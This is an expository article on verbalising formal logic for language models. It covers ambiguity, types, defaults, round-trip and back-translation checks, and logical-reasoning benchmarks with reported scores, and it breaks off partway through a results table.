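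Jana and colleagues are concerned with how often the translator makes a mistake, and Ranta with how anyone would find out, so both can be right. The few available figures are consistent with this. Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4 to verbalise formal statements in 2024, and according to Ranta's slides about 70% of the results were "more or less acceptable". A smaller model trained on those pairs produced acceptable formalisations only 16 to 18% of the time. The comparison involves two different models, and today's are far better than either, but verbalisation had a much higher success rate. Even so, nearly a third of the verbalised sentences were wrong or poor, and nothing distinguished them from the acceptable ones.

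Ranta qualifies his contrast by noting that Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Whether a formula is turned into a sentence or a sentence into a formula, a person or a fallible model has to judge whether the two have the same meaning. Formalisation also has Lean's check, but this removes only some of the bad results.

The argument from completeness also has a gap, because a formula doesn't define its own predicates. A model that reads the label HandlesCash as English will usually guess its meaning correctly. But if the company uses the label to include card payments, the model can't tell that from the formula. Its sentence will then be wrong, and comparing the sentence with the formula won't reveal the error. With a symbol table, somebody at least has to decide on the wording.

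Ranta's approach seems better for short messages such as facts, rules and verdicts, because the formulas are small, the vocabulary is limited, and an error could mislead the receiving model without any person seeing it. For long proofs, a language model is currently the only real option.

Ranta would use language models to rank Informath's variants. Every variant already has the right meaning, so a poor choice would only make the style worse. Language models could also draft the symbol table, and early experiments suggest that an agent can write one alongside a formal proof. Somebody would still have to check the entries, but their number is limited. For the handbook rule, that means reading a handful of phrases once instead of every sentence the reasoner sends.

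## What the sentence keeps and what it loses

A language model given the sentence "Every employee who handles cash has a supervisor" doesn't receive the formula behind it, so it has to rely on what the sentence could mean. A sentence *preserves* a formula if every acceptable reading of the sentence is logically equivalent to that formula. Different wordings can preserve the same formula, but a sentence fails to preserve it if even one acceptable reading adds, drops or changes a claim.

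*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) uses a more lenient test. It checks formulas that language models have written for English sentences, and accepts a formula if it matches at least one admissible reading of the sentence. That suits the task, because any reasonable interpretation of the sentence will do. But when a reasoner turns a formula into a sentence and sends it to a language model, only the reading that matches the original formula is correct. The model may choose a different reading, and neither program would detect the mismatch.

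The word "acceptable" determines how strict the definition is. The grammar behind FOL-Proof gives "Some A is not P" a second reading, that no A is P. Clark and Katz point out that speakers would not ordinarily mean this. If such readings counted as acceptable, hardly any English sentence would preserve anything, so it is more useful to count only readings that a competent reader might adopt in the circumstances.

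The definition also takes the meaning of the predicates for granted. Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026), in *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, treat this as a separate criterion, grounding, which requires every symbol to denote the right concept. Their coverage criterion requires every claim in the source to appear in the translation. It applies to whole messages, because a message can omit a formula even when each of its sentences preserves its own.

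### Scope and grouping

The cash rule fails the definition because of the order of its quantifiers. If Ana and Carla are the only cashiers and each has just one supervisor, a different person in each case, the company satisfies the reasoner's formula. It does not satisfy the stronger reading, which requires one person to supervise everyone who handles cash.

The two readings also lead to different conclusions. Suppose a model receives the rule, the names of the two cashiers and the fact that Dana is Ana's only supervisor. If the rule means that one person supervises every cashier, that person must be Dana, so Dana supervises Carla too. The reasoner's formula implies only that somebody supervises Carla.

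Negation can also make a sentence ambiguous. "Every number is not even" can mean that no number is even, which is false because 4 is even, or that not every number is even, which is true because 3 is odd. Readers disagree about such sentences, and the proverb "All that glitters is not gold" shows how natural the "not every" reading can be. Ranta's Informath leaves out such wordings because they are ambiguous.

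The sentence also loses the formula's brackets. In Clark and Katz's example "Every student saw a teacher with a telescope", either the students or the teacher may have the telescope, and the students may or may not all have seen the same teacher. That makes four readings, and a formula can express only one of them.

Plurals can hide whether a claim is about each thing or about the group as a whole. As Ranta notes, "a, b and c are equal" splits into claims about pairs, but "all vectors in X are linearly independent" does not. Vectors are linearly independent if none of them is a linear combination of the others. Any two of the vectors (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1) are independent, but the three together are not, because (1,1) is the sum of the other two.

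Ranta cites Ganesalingam's book *The Language of Mathematics*, which found that mathematical prose is full of grammatical ambiguities that the meaning always resolves. The meaning of handbook rules offers weaker clues. For example, a reader can't use knowledge of cash or supervisors to work out whether one person must supervise everybody.

### Types

A formal language often requires a type for every variable, such as natural number or real number, but English sentences routinely leave types out. *ITPEVAL* (Wu, George and Anandkumar, 2026), a benchmark for translation between four proof assistants, gives an example from a 1983 mathematics competition. The numbers x, y and z all exceed 1, and w is positive. The logarithm of w is 24 to base x, 40 to base y and 12 to base xyz, and the task is to show that it is 60 to base z.

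The benchmark's Lean version declares x, y, z and w as natural numbers. Wu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate the English problem into formal code, the code back into English, and that English into code again. Both of the model's formal versions declare the variables as real numbers. The English problem had already lost the natural-number type. It describes w only as "a positive number" and gives no type for x, y and z, so real numbers are a sensible reading.

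Wu and colleagues call the new statement "strictly weaker", but it appears to be stronger. The new statement covers all real numbers above 1, including the natural numbers, so it entails the original. The original does not entail the new statement, because it does not cover cases such as x = 2.5. A translation that entails the reference without being entailed by it is stronger by the definition in Wu and colleagues' own appendix.

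Here the stronger claim also happens to be true. In other cases, changing the type makes a true statement false. For example, "No number lies strictly between 0 and 1" is true for natural numbers but false for reals. Claims of existence instead become weaker when the type changes from natural numbers to reals, because there are more candidates. "Some number multiplied by itself gives 2" is true only for reals.

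Lean does not detect such a change, because both versions are well-formed. Wu and colleagues tested 322 statements that five models had translated into Lean from other proof assistants and that Lean had accepted. They tried to derive each translation from the reference statement and the reference from the translation. Each derivation had to use the statement it started from, since otherwise any two provable theorems would count as equivalent. Both directions succeeded for 174 translations (54%). For 16, only the derivation from the reference succeeded, which suggests that the translation was weaker. Neither direction succeeded for the other 132. Some of these failures may involve equivalent statements that the limited proof search could not connect. Still, the translations did not pass through English, so English cannot be the only source of changes in meaning.

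Ordinary mathematical prose tends to treat numbers as a single kind, and one of Ranta's encodings does the same. In a message to a model, it seems safer to write "natural numbers" in full.

### Hidden conventions

Even when the type is correct, a sentence can omit a convention. In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers stops at 0, so 2 − 3 is 0 and 2 − 3 + 3 is 3. The sentence "Two minus three plus three is three" looks like a mistake, although Lean can prove the formula. Conversely, "Subtracting 1 from a number and then adding 1 gives the original number" sounds obviously true, but it fails for Lean's natural number 0, where the result is 1.

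A model could be right to reject the first sentence and a reasoner right to accept the formula, because the model would be using ordinary subtraction and the reasoner Lean's. The same expression over Lean's integers gives 2, so only the type shows which subtraction applies, and Informath leaves the type out of its equations. Adding "where subtraction never goes below 0" would prevent the misunderstanding.

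### Context and exceptions

Many of Cyc's rules depend on assumptions that do not appear in the rules themselves. Cyc groups its statements into contexts, also called microtheories, each with assumptions that apply to everything in it. About 10,000 of these contexts have names. Rules in the context for 2023, for example, don't have to begin with "In the year 2023". According to Lenat and Marcus, this makes statements much shorter and reasoning within a context faster. Contexts also separate claims that would otherwise conflict. In the Star Wars context there are several Jedi, and in the real-world context there are none. If we verbalise both claims without their contexts, they contradict each other.

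Default rules add another complication because their exceptions can have exceptions. In Lenat and Marcus's example, teachers today are typically sedentary. Gym teachers are an exception, but a gym teacher recovering from an injury may be an exception to that exception.

Suppose Cyc sends a model only "Teachers are sedentary" and "Carla is a gym teacher". If the model takes the rule to cover all teachers, it concludes that Carla is sedentary, while Cyc concludes the opposite. If Cyc also sends "Gym teachers are not sedentary", the same reading makes Carla both sedentary and not sedentary. If the model passed that reading back as ordinary first-order formulas, a reasoner could derive any statement from the contradiction. The English rule also leaves out the date and place it applies to, so the model might apply it to a village school in 1850, which Cyc's rule did not cover.

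A better message would be "In 2023, teachers are typically sedentary, but gym teachers are an exception." This takes 12 words instead of three, and it still leaves out the exceptions for individuals. (Strictly, the definition of preservation needs adjusting here, because one exception does not make a default rule false. A natural test is whether the sentence and the rule support the same conclusions when the same exceptions are known.)

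When Cyc reasons from default rules, it collects arguments for and against each answer and generally prefers the more specific ones. In Lenat and Marcus's example, most Spaniards speak mainly Spanish at home, but most residents of Vitoria speak mainly Basque. Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria, so Cyc prefers the argument for Basque. The sentence "Fred speaks mainly Basque at home" gives the result but omits the argument for Spanish. A model could easily treat the result as a recorded fact and keep it when better evidence arrives.

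### Unstated facts and names

Suppose the reasoner's records state that Ana and Carla handle cash and don't mention Ben. Under the *closed-world* convention, common in databases, anything the records don't contain or imply is false, so Ben does not handle cash, whereas under the *open-world* convention of first-order logic, we don't know whether he does. The sentence "Ana and Carla handle cash" is compatible with both conventions. Lenat and Marcus say a trustworthy AI needs to distinguish between failing to conclude something and concluding that it is false.

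Benchmarks also differ on this point. Clark and Katz used a closed-world version of ProofWriter, a set of reasoning questions. FOLIO, one of two datasets audited in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026), has a third answer, "Unknown", for conclusions that the premises neither establish nor rule out. A model therefore has to use the benchmark's convention to answer correctly.

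In first-order logic, two names can refer to the same person unless something rules it out. If Dana supervises Ana and the night manager supervises Ana, it does not follow that Ana has two supervisors, because Dana may be the night manager. The English sentence "Dana and the night manager supervise Ana", however, strongly suggests two people. Cyc needs a basis for concluding even that Bullwinkle the Moose and Mickey Mouse are different individuals. Listing such facts pair by pair would take more than 10²⁰ entries, so Cyc's staff wrote a single default rule that two biological groups have no members in common unless one is a subgroup of the other.

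Verbalisation can also merge things that the formulas keep separate. A reasoner may store two employees as ana_17 and ana_42 while its templates print "Ana" for both. Ordinary words do this too, such as "pen", which Lenat and Marcus mention can mean a writing instrument or a penitentiary.

Spelling can have the opposite effect. In one FOLIO story, the original formula has "bonne" where it should have "bonnie". A person would see a typo, but a reasoner treats these as two names with no stated connection, so it can't apply facts about bonne to bonnie.

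### The audit behind the 48% figure

Clark and Katz write that human audits found that "up to 48%" of sentences have several legitimate interpretations. The figure comes from the audit by Brunello and colleagues. Two reviewers with backgrounds in mathematics or computer science each went through half of the items, checked the other's half and settled disagreements by discussion. They called a sentence ambiguous if they could defend two or more non-equivalent formulas for it with the predicates and their meanings fixed.

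| Dataset | Origin | Items reviewed | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| MALLS | Sentences and formulas by GPT-4 | 100 | 48 (48%) |
| FOLIO | Stories and conclusions for testing inference | 275 | 45 (16.4%) |
| GGC | Exercises from a logic textbook | 213 | 18 (8.4%) |

The 48% describes the first 100 test sentences of one dataset, MALLS, which an AI model wrote. FOLIO's percentage is not quite a rate per sentence, because 73 of its items are whole stories of about six sentences. Brunello and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard way to flag ambiguity and that other reviewers might get somewhat different counts. The textbook exercises are probably the best guide to what a careful verbaliser could achieve, since their authors wrote them for translation into logic. The exercises' ambiguity rate was less than a fifth of the rate for MALLS.

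Clark and Katz illustrate the figure with "Every student read a book", which may or may not mean that they all read the same book. None of the audit's six recurring kinds of ambiguity involves this choice between quantifier orders. Most concern small words such as "some", "or", "if" and "the", which ordinary readers rarely pause over but logicians need a convention to interpret.

An ambiguous sentence doesn't necessarily lead to a misunderstanding. The reviewers chose one formula for each ambiguous sentence, and Brunello and colleagues then tested three models against the corrected datasets. On MALLS, Google's Gemma 4 31B-it produced an equivalent formula for 84 of the 100 sentences, including 44 of the 52 unambiguous ones (85%). It must therefore have matched the reviewers' choice for 40 of the 48 ambiguous ones (83%). The other two models did better on the ambiguous sentences than on the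 rest. The sample is small, but it suggests that models and people often share default readings. However, a reasoner's formula may not follow those defaults, and then the shared default makes a misreading more likely.

### What fuller wording can repair

All six kinds of ambiguity in the audit can be resolved by adding a few words. The table gives a wording for each and the number of words it adds.

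| Sentence | Open question | Clearer wording | Extra words |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Some pets are not mammals" | One pet, or at least two? | "At least one pet is not a mammal" | 3 |
| "Peter's pets are all either monkeys or birds" | Could a pet be both? | Add "but not both" | 3 |
| "X can be categorized as A, B, and C" | Can the categories overlap? | Add "and these may overlap" | 4 |
| "An organization is non-profit if …" | Can it qualify in another way? | "if and only if" | 3 |
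| "The cube is red" | Is there only one cube? | "There is exactly one cube, and it is red" | 5 |
| "A child has a mother" | Every child, or a particular one? | "Every child has a mother" | 0 |

The clearer wording has to match the formula. If the formula contains the ordinary logical "or", the wording should be "or both", and "but not both" would be a mistake.

We can add "not necessarily the same one" to the cash rule, which makes it five words longer. We can also use an equivalent formula and write "No employee who handles cash lacks a supervisor." This is as long as the original and is unlikely to suggest a single shared supervisor. The double negative makes it slightly harder to read, but a program that generates many equivalent sentences could look for such wordings.

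Other repairs need to appear only once in a message. For example, a reasoner could begin with "These rules apply to the Leeds shop in December 2026. Anything not stated is unknown. Different names stand for different people." These 21 words cover context, missing facts and names, however many rules follow. The reasoner may include the last sentence only if its own formulas guarantee it. The opening works much like one of Cyc's contexts and has the same weakness, since a rule loses its assumptions when someone copies it into another conversation.

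Even a long sentence cannot list every exception to a default rule, because nobody knows them all in advance. At best, it can mark the rule as a default and give the exceptions relevant to the case at hand. It also cannot recover meaning that the formula never contained, such as whether "handles cash" includes card payments.

### What sentences add

A reasoner can connect two predicates only if some formula links them. Given CoversTill(carla), it cannot apply the cash rule to Carla without another rule that people who cover the till handle cash. A language model given "Carla covers the till" can make the connection from what it has learned about shops. It can also use such knowledge to choose between readings of an ambiguous sentence, as people do with Swedish kings and mothers.

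The same knowledge can bring in premises that the reasoner doesn't have. Brunello and colleagues compared FOLIO's human-written answers with those a solver derived from the dataset's original formulas, and the two disagreed 18% of the time. Faulty formulas caused most of the disagreements, but in about 2% of cases the human answer depended on background knowledge that the text left out. The reviewers added that knowledge explicitly.

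The extra premise in the cash rule is that people don't supervise themselves. Suppose Ana runs the shop alone and the reasoner's records contain nobody and nothing else that could supervise her. The reasoner concludes from the formula that Ana supervises herself. A model that reads the English rule is more likely to conclude that the shop is breaking it. By the definition, the sentence doesn't preserve the formula, and adding "possibly themselves" would fix that. But the handbook's author almost certainly meant that people can't supervise themselves, so the formula should be corrected instead.

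## Measuring the loss by translating there and back

A person has to read carefully to decide whether a sentence preserves a formula's meaning, and nobody can do that for tens of thousands of sentences. A *round trip* automates the check by translating the formula into a sentence, translating the sentence back into a formula, and comparing the result with the original. Since both are formulas, a prover can usually determine whether they are equivalent.

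### Why shared words mislead

An older method compares the machine's sentence with one written by a person and counts the words they share. The best-known score of this kind, BLEU, is based on matching runs of one to four words and ranges from 0 to 1.

*Autonomous Evaluation of LLMs for Truth Maintenance and Reasoning Tasks* (Karia, Bramblett and colleagues, 2024) uses the sentence "the weather status was sunny yesterday and is raining today" to show that BLEU can give a high score to a sentence whose meaning has changed. Adding "not" before "raining" makes the sentence wrong about today, but it still scores 0.74 against the original. Of the new sentence's 11 words, 10 match the original, as do 8 of its 10 two-word runs, 6 of its 9 three-word runs and 5 of its 8 four-word runs. BLEU multiplies these four fractions and takes the fourth root, which gives 0.74.

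A faithful rewording can score much lower. "No employee who handles cash lacks a supervisor" is equivalent to the handbook's "Every employee who handles cash has a supervisor", but scores only 0.41 by the same calculation.

### The procedure

Karia and colleagues compare formulas instead. Their test has five steps:

1. A program generates a random formula from a grammar.
2. A language model receives the formula and a list of its vocabulary, and describes the formula in English without copying the notation.
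3. The program clears the model's context, so that the formula is no longer in the prompt.
4. The same model receives the English description and turns it into a formula.
5. A prover checks whether the new formula is equivalent to the original. If it is, the trip passes, and the new formula can go round again.

In the grammar for propositional logic, a formula is a variable, the negation of a formula, or two formulas joined by ∧ or ∨ ("or"). The program can build a short formula by starting with two formulas joined by ∧ and replacing each with a negated variable, which gives (¬p11 ∧ ¬p8). One of the models described this as "not the case that both proposition p11 and proposition p8 are true". From that description, it produced ¬(p11 ∧ p8).

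Let p11 mean that Ana handles cash and p8 that Ben does. The original formula means that neither of them handles cash, and the new one means that they don't both handle it. If Ana handles cash and Ben doesn't, the original is false and the new formula is true, so translating there and back didn't preserve the meaning. The error occurred in translating the formula into a sentence, and the faulty sentence was then translated back correctly.

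This test needs no reference sentences and accepts any wording that leads back to an equivalent formula. The program can always generate new formulas, so a model can't have memorised the answers. The prover ran out of time on only 0.66% of the results. It also checks equivalence more accurately than the models, which tended to call formulas equivalent when they weren't.

### When two mistakes cancel

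If the model had turned "not both" back into ¬p11 ∧ ¬p8, the trip would have passed despite the wrong sentence. Karia and colleagues give the probability of such a false pass as

(1 − p_I)(1 − p_A)p_H

Here p_I is the probability that the model verbalises a formula accurately, and p_A is the probability that it formalises a sentence accurately. The last factor, p_H, is the probability that the second mistake restores the original meaning when both translations are wrong. If p_I and p_A are 0.9 and p_H is 0.1, the product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. Out of 1,000 round trips, 810 would pass with both translations right and one would pass by luck.

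The paper's definition of p_H is slightly different, because it assumes only that the sentence is wrong. Under that definition, p_H already includes the second mistake, so the factor (1 − p_A) should be left out. The same numbers would then give 0.01, or ten lucky passes instead of one.

For repeated trips, Karia and colleagues raise each factor to the power of the number of trips. With our numbers, three trips would all pass by luck only once in a billion attempts. But this assumes the mistakes are independent, although the same model makes all of them. A model that writes "not both" when it should write "neither" may well also read "not both" as "neither". In that case p_H is close to 1, and the third trip will probably pass for the same reason as the first.

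Karia and colleagues expect p_H to approach 0 as models improve, but there is reason to doubt this.

 

*FaithformBench* (2026), a benchmark for formalising mathematical reasoning, found that the systems best at translating correct steps were also the most prone to silently correcting wrong ones. Suppose a theorem holds only for non-zero numbers and the verbaliser leaves out "non-zero". A strong formaliser may recognise the theorem and restore the condition, in which case the round-trip test will pass even though the verbalised theorem is false.

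Machine translation has the same problem. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a paper on checking farm machinery manuals across languages, cites early work in which the idiom "tit for tat" was translated badly, yet translating it back reproduced the original perfectly. In the same work, the BLEU scores of outward translations had almost no correlation with those of round trips.

The error term also leaves out ambiguity, which can make a round trip pass misleadingly even when neither translation contains a mistake. If a model puts the cash rule in the handbook's words and then reads its own sentence as intended, the round trip passes, but another model may still choose the single-supervisor reading. It therefore makes sense to have a different model translate back, ideally the one that will receive the reasoner's messages.

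### Scores from 2024 and since

Karia and colleagues tested 17 models on about 85,000 different expressions in five datasets. Two datasets contain propositional logic, two contain first-order logic (one with invented names and one with English verbs and people's names), and one contains regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. On logic formulas with more than 20 operators, such as ∧ and ¬, no model kept the meaning more than half the time.

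The exception was the dataset Karia and colleagues used to tune the prompts, where GPT-4o was nearly perfect even on formulas with dozens of operators, so length alone doesn't explain the failures. These formulas consist of groups of three variables, some negated, with "or" inside each group and "and" between groups. In the failures, they often found that models had misunderstood which operator applies first or had misplaced brackets, and the regular pattern makes both mistakes less likely.

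Most handbook rules are short, so the scores for small formulas are more relevant. GPT-4o passed 79% of round trips with first-order formulas of up to six operators, and 32% with formulas of up to 30. The prompt also asked for descriptions from which someone could reconstruct the formula. This encourages English such as "the predicate pred3 holds true with parameters p5 and x1", which is closer to a formula read aloud than to a handbook rule.

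The newest models Karia and colleagues tested were OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which they tried on about 400 formulas and found unreliable too. Today's models would very likely score higher.

Wu and colleagues later ran round trips of a different design, starting from an English theorem and using five models and four proof assistants. For Rocq and HOL Light, about a third of the outputs passed the proof assistant's check after each of the two formalisations. About 11% passed for Lean, and 4.3% passed for Isabelle at the end of the trip. These checks don't compare meanings, so they can miss a changed type like the one in the logarithm problem. The percentages therefore can't show whether models have improved since 2024.

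### Finding and repairing the faulty step

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) uses 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law. A model formalises each rule, verbalises the resulting formula and formalises that sentence. A solver then compares the two formulas. The steps from the first formula to the second are the same round trip that Karia and colleagues used, except that the formulas come from real rules.

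When the formulas differ, a model reads all four texts and identifies the earliest step that lost meaning. Another model call repairs that step, and the system redoes everything after it, for up to three rounds. The table shows how many rules ended with equivalent formulas and compares this targeted repair with redoing the whole round trip.

| Rules | Translating model | No repair | Redoing the whole trip | Repair, same model diagnosing | Repair, Claude diagnosing |
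|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 64.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 84.7% | 82.7% | 90.7% |
| Wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 81.8% | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 85.5% | 78.9% | 94.7% |

Even with these much newer models, between a third and just over half of the round trips failed without repair. Targeted repair worked well when Claude made the diagnosis. In two further runs on the wildlife rules, it no longer outperformed redoing the trip with Claude, but it still needed fewer calls to the model. No method could repair 26 of the rules, many of which had nested conditions or exceptions. In some cases the verbaliser restated an exception as a positive rule, and the formaliser then inverted its meaning.

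GPT-5.2's diagnoses were poor. It identified the formalisation of the law as the faulty step in 83% of its diagnoses for traffic and 97% for wildlife, but a mistake in that step cannot make the round trip fail by itself. If the verbaliser and the second formalisation both preserve meaning, the final formula is equivalent to the first, even if the first misrepresents the law. A failed round trip therefore means that at least one of these two later steps did not preserve meaning, though a clumsy first formula may have made that more likely.

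Much of the problem came from the prompt's instruction to examine the steps in order and stop at the first fault. When Amrollahi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to diagnose the same failed round trips by considering all the steps together, the share of first-round diagnoses in which it named the formalisation of the law fell from 84% to 9% for traffic and from 96% to 16% for wildlife.

Claude attributed the loss to the return leg (formalising) in 55% of its traffic diagnoses and 60% of its wildlife diagnoses, and to the outward leg (verbalising) in 21% and 8%. This agrees with earlier evidence that models verbalise better than they formalise. However, when one of the researchers examined 11 failed trips without seeing the model's diagnosis, the researcher and the model agreed on only seven, so a model's diagnosis is weak evidence of where meaning was lost, even though a failed trip does show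 that some was.

We could locate the fault more reliably by controlling one of the two translations. If Informath writes the sentence, its rules limit what can go wrong in the translation into natural language, so most failures will come from ambiguity or from the translation back. If a language model writes the sentence, we could give that sentence to several different formalisers. If they all return the same wrong formula, the sentence is probably at fault.

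### What a pass says about the starting formula

For the same reason, a wrong formula can pass the round trip as well as a right one. This helps to explain why most of the deliberately altered formulas passed formal round trips on two of Clark and Katz's benchmarks. The problem matters mainly for replies, where we want to check the formula itself.

Amrollahi and colleagues found some connection between passing the round trip and starting from a correct formula. The researcher judged 13 of 14 formulas from passing trips faithful to the law, compared with 8 of 11 from failing ones. These numbers are too small to establish a difference, but they show that a trip can fail even when its starting formula is correct. Before any repair, a separate language model compared each law with the verbalised formula and rated the two as unrelated or contradictory for 15% of the passing rules and 24% of the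 failing ones. A likely reason is that difficult rules cause errors at every step, including the one the solver cannot check.

### Blind back-translation

When an English original exists, we can translate the formula back into English and compare the result with the original. The translator must be *blind*, meaning that it doesn't see the original, because otherwise it might repeat the original instead of translating the formula.

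Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, used this method to audit Lean versions of textbooks. One model translates the Lean statement into English, and a model from a different family judges whether this back-translation implies the textbook statement and whether the textbook statement implies the back-translation. If both implications hold, they count the Lean statement as faithful. If only the back-translation implies the textbook statement, they count the Lean statement as stronger and accept it. If the back-translation doesn't imply the textbook statement, they count the Lean statement as different.

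Checking whether the original and translated statements imply each other shows what kind of change occurred. For example, one textbook theorem covers square matrices of every size, but the Lean version proves it only for sizes 1 to 7, so it is weaker. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) applies a similar check to individual clauses, so a missing condition appears as a clause with no counterpart.

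Meek and colleagues also had a model compare the Lean code directly with the textbook. They applied both methods to their own project, OpenMath, and to the output of two other systems. The last row of the table gives the agreement we would expect if the two sets of verdicts were unrelated.

| | OpenMath | M2F | RepoProver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different, by direct comparison | 42% | 25% | 18% |
| Different, by back-translation | 40% | 26% | 19% |
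| Agreement between the methods | 72.6% | 74.7% | 78.4% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 52% | 62% | 70% |

The totals are almost identical, but the methods disagree on more than a fifth of the individual statements. For RepoProver, they agree only slightly more often than they would by chance. Back-translation may therefore give a fair estimate of how many statements in a project are wrong, but it is a poor guide to which ones. For M2F, nearly all the "textbook" statements were descriptions that M2F had generated itself, so its figures mainly measure consistency. Two of the researchers regraded 20 of the direct verdicts and agreed with 18. In the other two, the judge mistook a common Lean convention for an added assumption.

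An earlier hand check gave less support to judges that compare two English texts. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning with Formal/Informal Statements* (2025) reports that only 67% of one set of formalisations were correct, far from the figure such a judge had given.

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tests whether translating formal statements back into English helps. Its benchmark has 3,234 pairs, each with an English requirement and a formal statement in Lean, Isabelle, Rocq or Dafny (a programming language with built-in specifications). In one Dafny example, the requirement is to remove the front element of an array, but the blind translation of the specification describes an array without its last element, which makes the mistake easy to see.

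The score is the average of the share of faithful statements accepted and the share of faulty ones rejected. Blind back-translation scored 87.9 to 93.1, depending on the language. A single call that compared the requirement with the formal statement scored 79.6 to 84.0, or 83.0 to 88.9 when its prompt included a list of harmless rewrites and common errors. When the translator could see the requirement, the share of faulty statements rejected fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points.

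Most of the improvement came from accepting more of the faithful statements. For Lean, the share of faulty statements caught fell from 95.9% with the better single call to 88.4%, which is a poor tradeoff when a missed error is worse than a false alarm. The benefit also depends on the judge. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 91.4 to 94.8 in a plain single call, and its score with a back-translation was within a point of its score with the longer prompt alone.

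## How well models reason from verbalised facts and rules

A sentence that preserves its formula's meaning is useful only if the model reasons correctly from it. To test this, researchers use a program to generate facts and rules as formulas, and a prover to work out what follows from them. Templates or a language model then turn the formulas into sentences. The tested model receives only the sentences and a question. Because the prover has already supplied the right answer, researchers can mark thousands of replies automatically and make the questions as hard as they like.

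Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, illustrate the design with four statements about an animal called Alice. Written as formulas and sentences, they are:

| Formula | Sentence |
|---|---|
| HasFur(alice) | Alice has fur. |
| Vertebrate(alice) | Alice is a vertebrate. |
| (HasFur(alice) ∧ Vertebrate(alice)) → Mammal(alice) | If Alice has fur and is a vertebrate, then Alice is a mammal. |
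| ∀x(Mammal(x) → ¬Bird(x)) | If anyone is a mammal, then they are not a bird. |

The model has to pick the one statement that follows from the facts and rules. In the example, the options include "Alice is cold-blooded" and the correct answer, "Alice is not a bird", which takes two steps to prove. The number of steps in the longest chain from the facts to the answer is the question's *depth*. In the real test, random five-letter strings replace the words for properties, as in "Alice is abcde", so the model can't rely on what it learned about animals in training. The wrong options are also hard to spot because the program first builds a complete proof for every option, then breaks all but one by removing or negating a single part.

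In other tests, the model must judge whether a statement is true, false or uncertain. If it is given the cash rule and told that Ana is an employee who handles cash, then "Somebody supervises Ana" is true, "Nobody supervises Ana" is false, and "Somebody supervises Ben" is uncertain. Scores should be interpreted in light of the question format, because guessing gets about 25% of four-option questions right, 33% of three-way questions and 50% of yes-or-no questions.

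### The first benchmarks

RuleTaker (2020), ProofWriter (2021) and PrOntoQA (2022) established this design. All three used templates such as "Every A is B", and their original questions required at most five reasoning steps. ProofWriter has a closed-world and an open-world version. PrOntoQA avoided real-world concepts and let experimenters check each step of a model's reasoning as well as the answer. These tests are now much less useful. In *Large Language Models Meet Symbolic Provers for Logical Reasoning Evaluation* (2025), Qi, Ma and colleagues found that GPT-4o answered every PrOntoQA question correctly, but only 67% of ProofWriter's. Models may also have seen the older benchmarks during training, as Zheng, Zhao and colleagues warn in *QMFOL* (2026).

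### Longer chains in more natural English

Qi and colleagues built a harder test, ProverQA, by working backwards from the conclusion. Their program picks a conclusion and a rule that could establish it, such as "if f₁ and f₂, then f₃". The prover Prover9 calculates which truth values f₁ and f₂ need, and the program then looks for rules that would establish those values. Once the chain is long enough, the language model Llama 3.1 70B puts it into words, guided by a short background story it has written about the main character. For example, one rule is that a character called Sawyer is a successful dancer if he dances well and has charisma.

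The model writes a general and a specific version of each rule, and uses the general one only if it agrees with common sense. "Everyone is either a musician or a poet, but not both" fails this test because there are other professions, so the model uses the specific version, which is about Sawyer alone.

ProverQA has 500 questions at each of three difficulty levels. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the models reasoned step by step in writing. Guessing would score about 33%.

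| Model | Easy (1–2 steps) | Medium (3–5 steps) | Hard (6–9 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.2 | 83.6 | 56.4 |
| Mistral Large | 92.6 | 75.8 | 52.2 |
| GPT-4o | 94.2 | 79.4 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.6 | 46.6 | 33.6 |

These models date from 2024, so the scores are no guide to current systems, but the experiment does show what makes a question harder. Qi and colleagues made two changes to the hard questions that don't affect the logic. Removing irrelevant facts and rules raised GPT-4o's score from 50.0% to 57.4%, and then putting the premises in the order in which the proof uses them raised it to 62.4%.

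The direction of reasoning matters too. Easy and medium questions mostly require reasoning forwards, from the "if" part of a rule to the "then" part, while hard ones also require reasoning backwards. For example, if nobody supervises Ben, the cash rule implies that Ben is not an employee who handles cash. The hard questions are longer and less direct than the medium ones, so the scores don't show how much each difference contributes.

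Writing out the reasoning helped less on harder questions. Averaged over seven models, it added 12.9 points on the easy questions and 3.9 on the hard ones.

All these figures depend on ProverQA's answers, which come from formulas. Zheng and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees the sentences kept the formulas' structure. If Llama changed the meaning of a rule, a model that read the sentence correctly could be marked wrong.

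### Is there a point of collapse?

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Logical Phase Transitions*, argue that accuracy doesn't fade gradually as questions get harder. In their account it holds up for a while and then collapses, much as water suddenly freezes. They extended the ProverQA method to a new set of 1,500 test questions and gave each one a complexity score:

complexity = √(weighted count of logical symbols + 2 × number of reasoning steps)

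Each "and" or "or" counts 1, each quantifier or negation 2, each "if … then" 3, and each "either … or, but not both" 3.5. The cash rule contains two quantifiers, one "and" and one "if … then", which makes 4 + 1 + 3 = 8. Applying it to Ana takes one step, which adds 2 and brings the total to 10. The score is the square root of the total, about 3.2.

Zhang and colleagues tested 16 models and sorted the questions into nine bands of rising complexity. These are the percentages for three of the stronger models:

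| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 100 | 95 | 82 | 84 | 79 | 70 | 46 | 32 | 34 |
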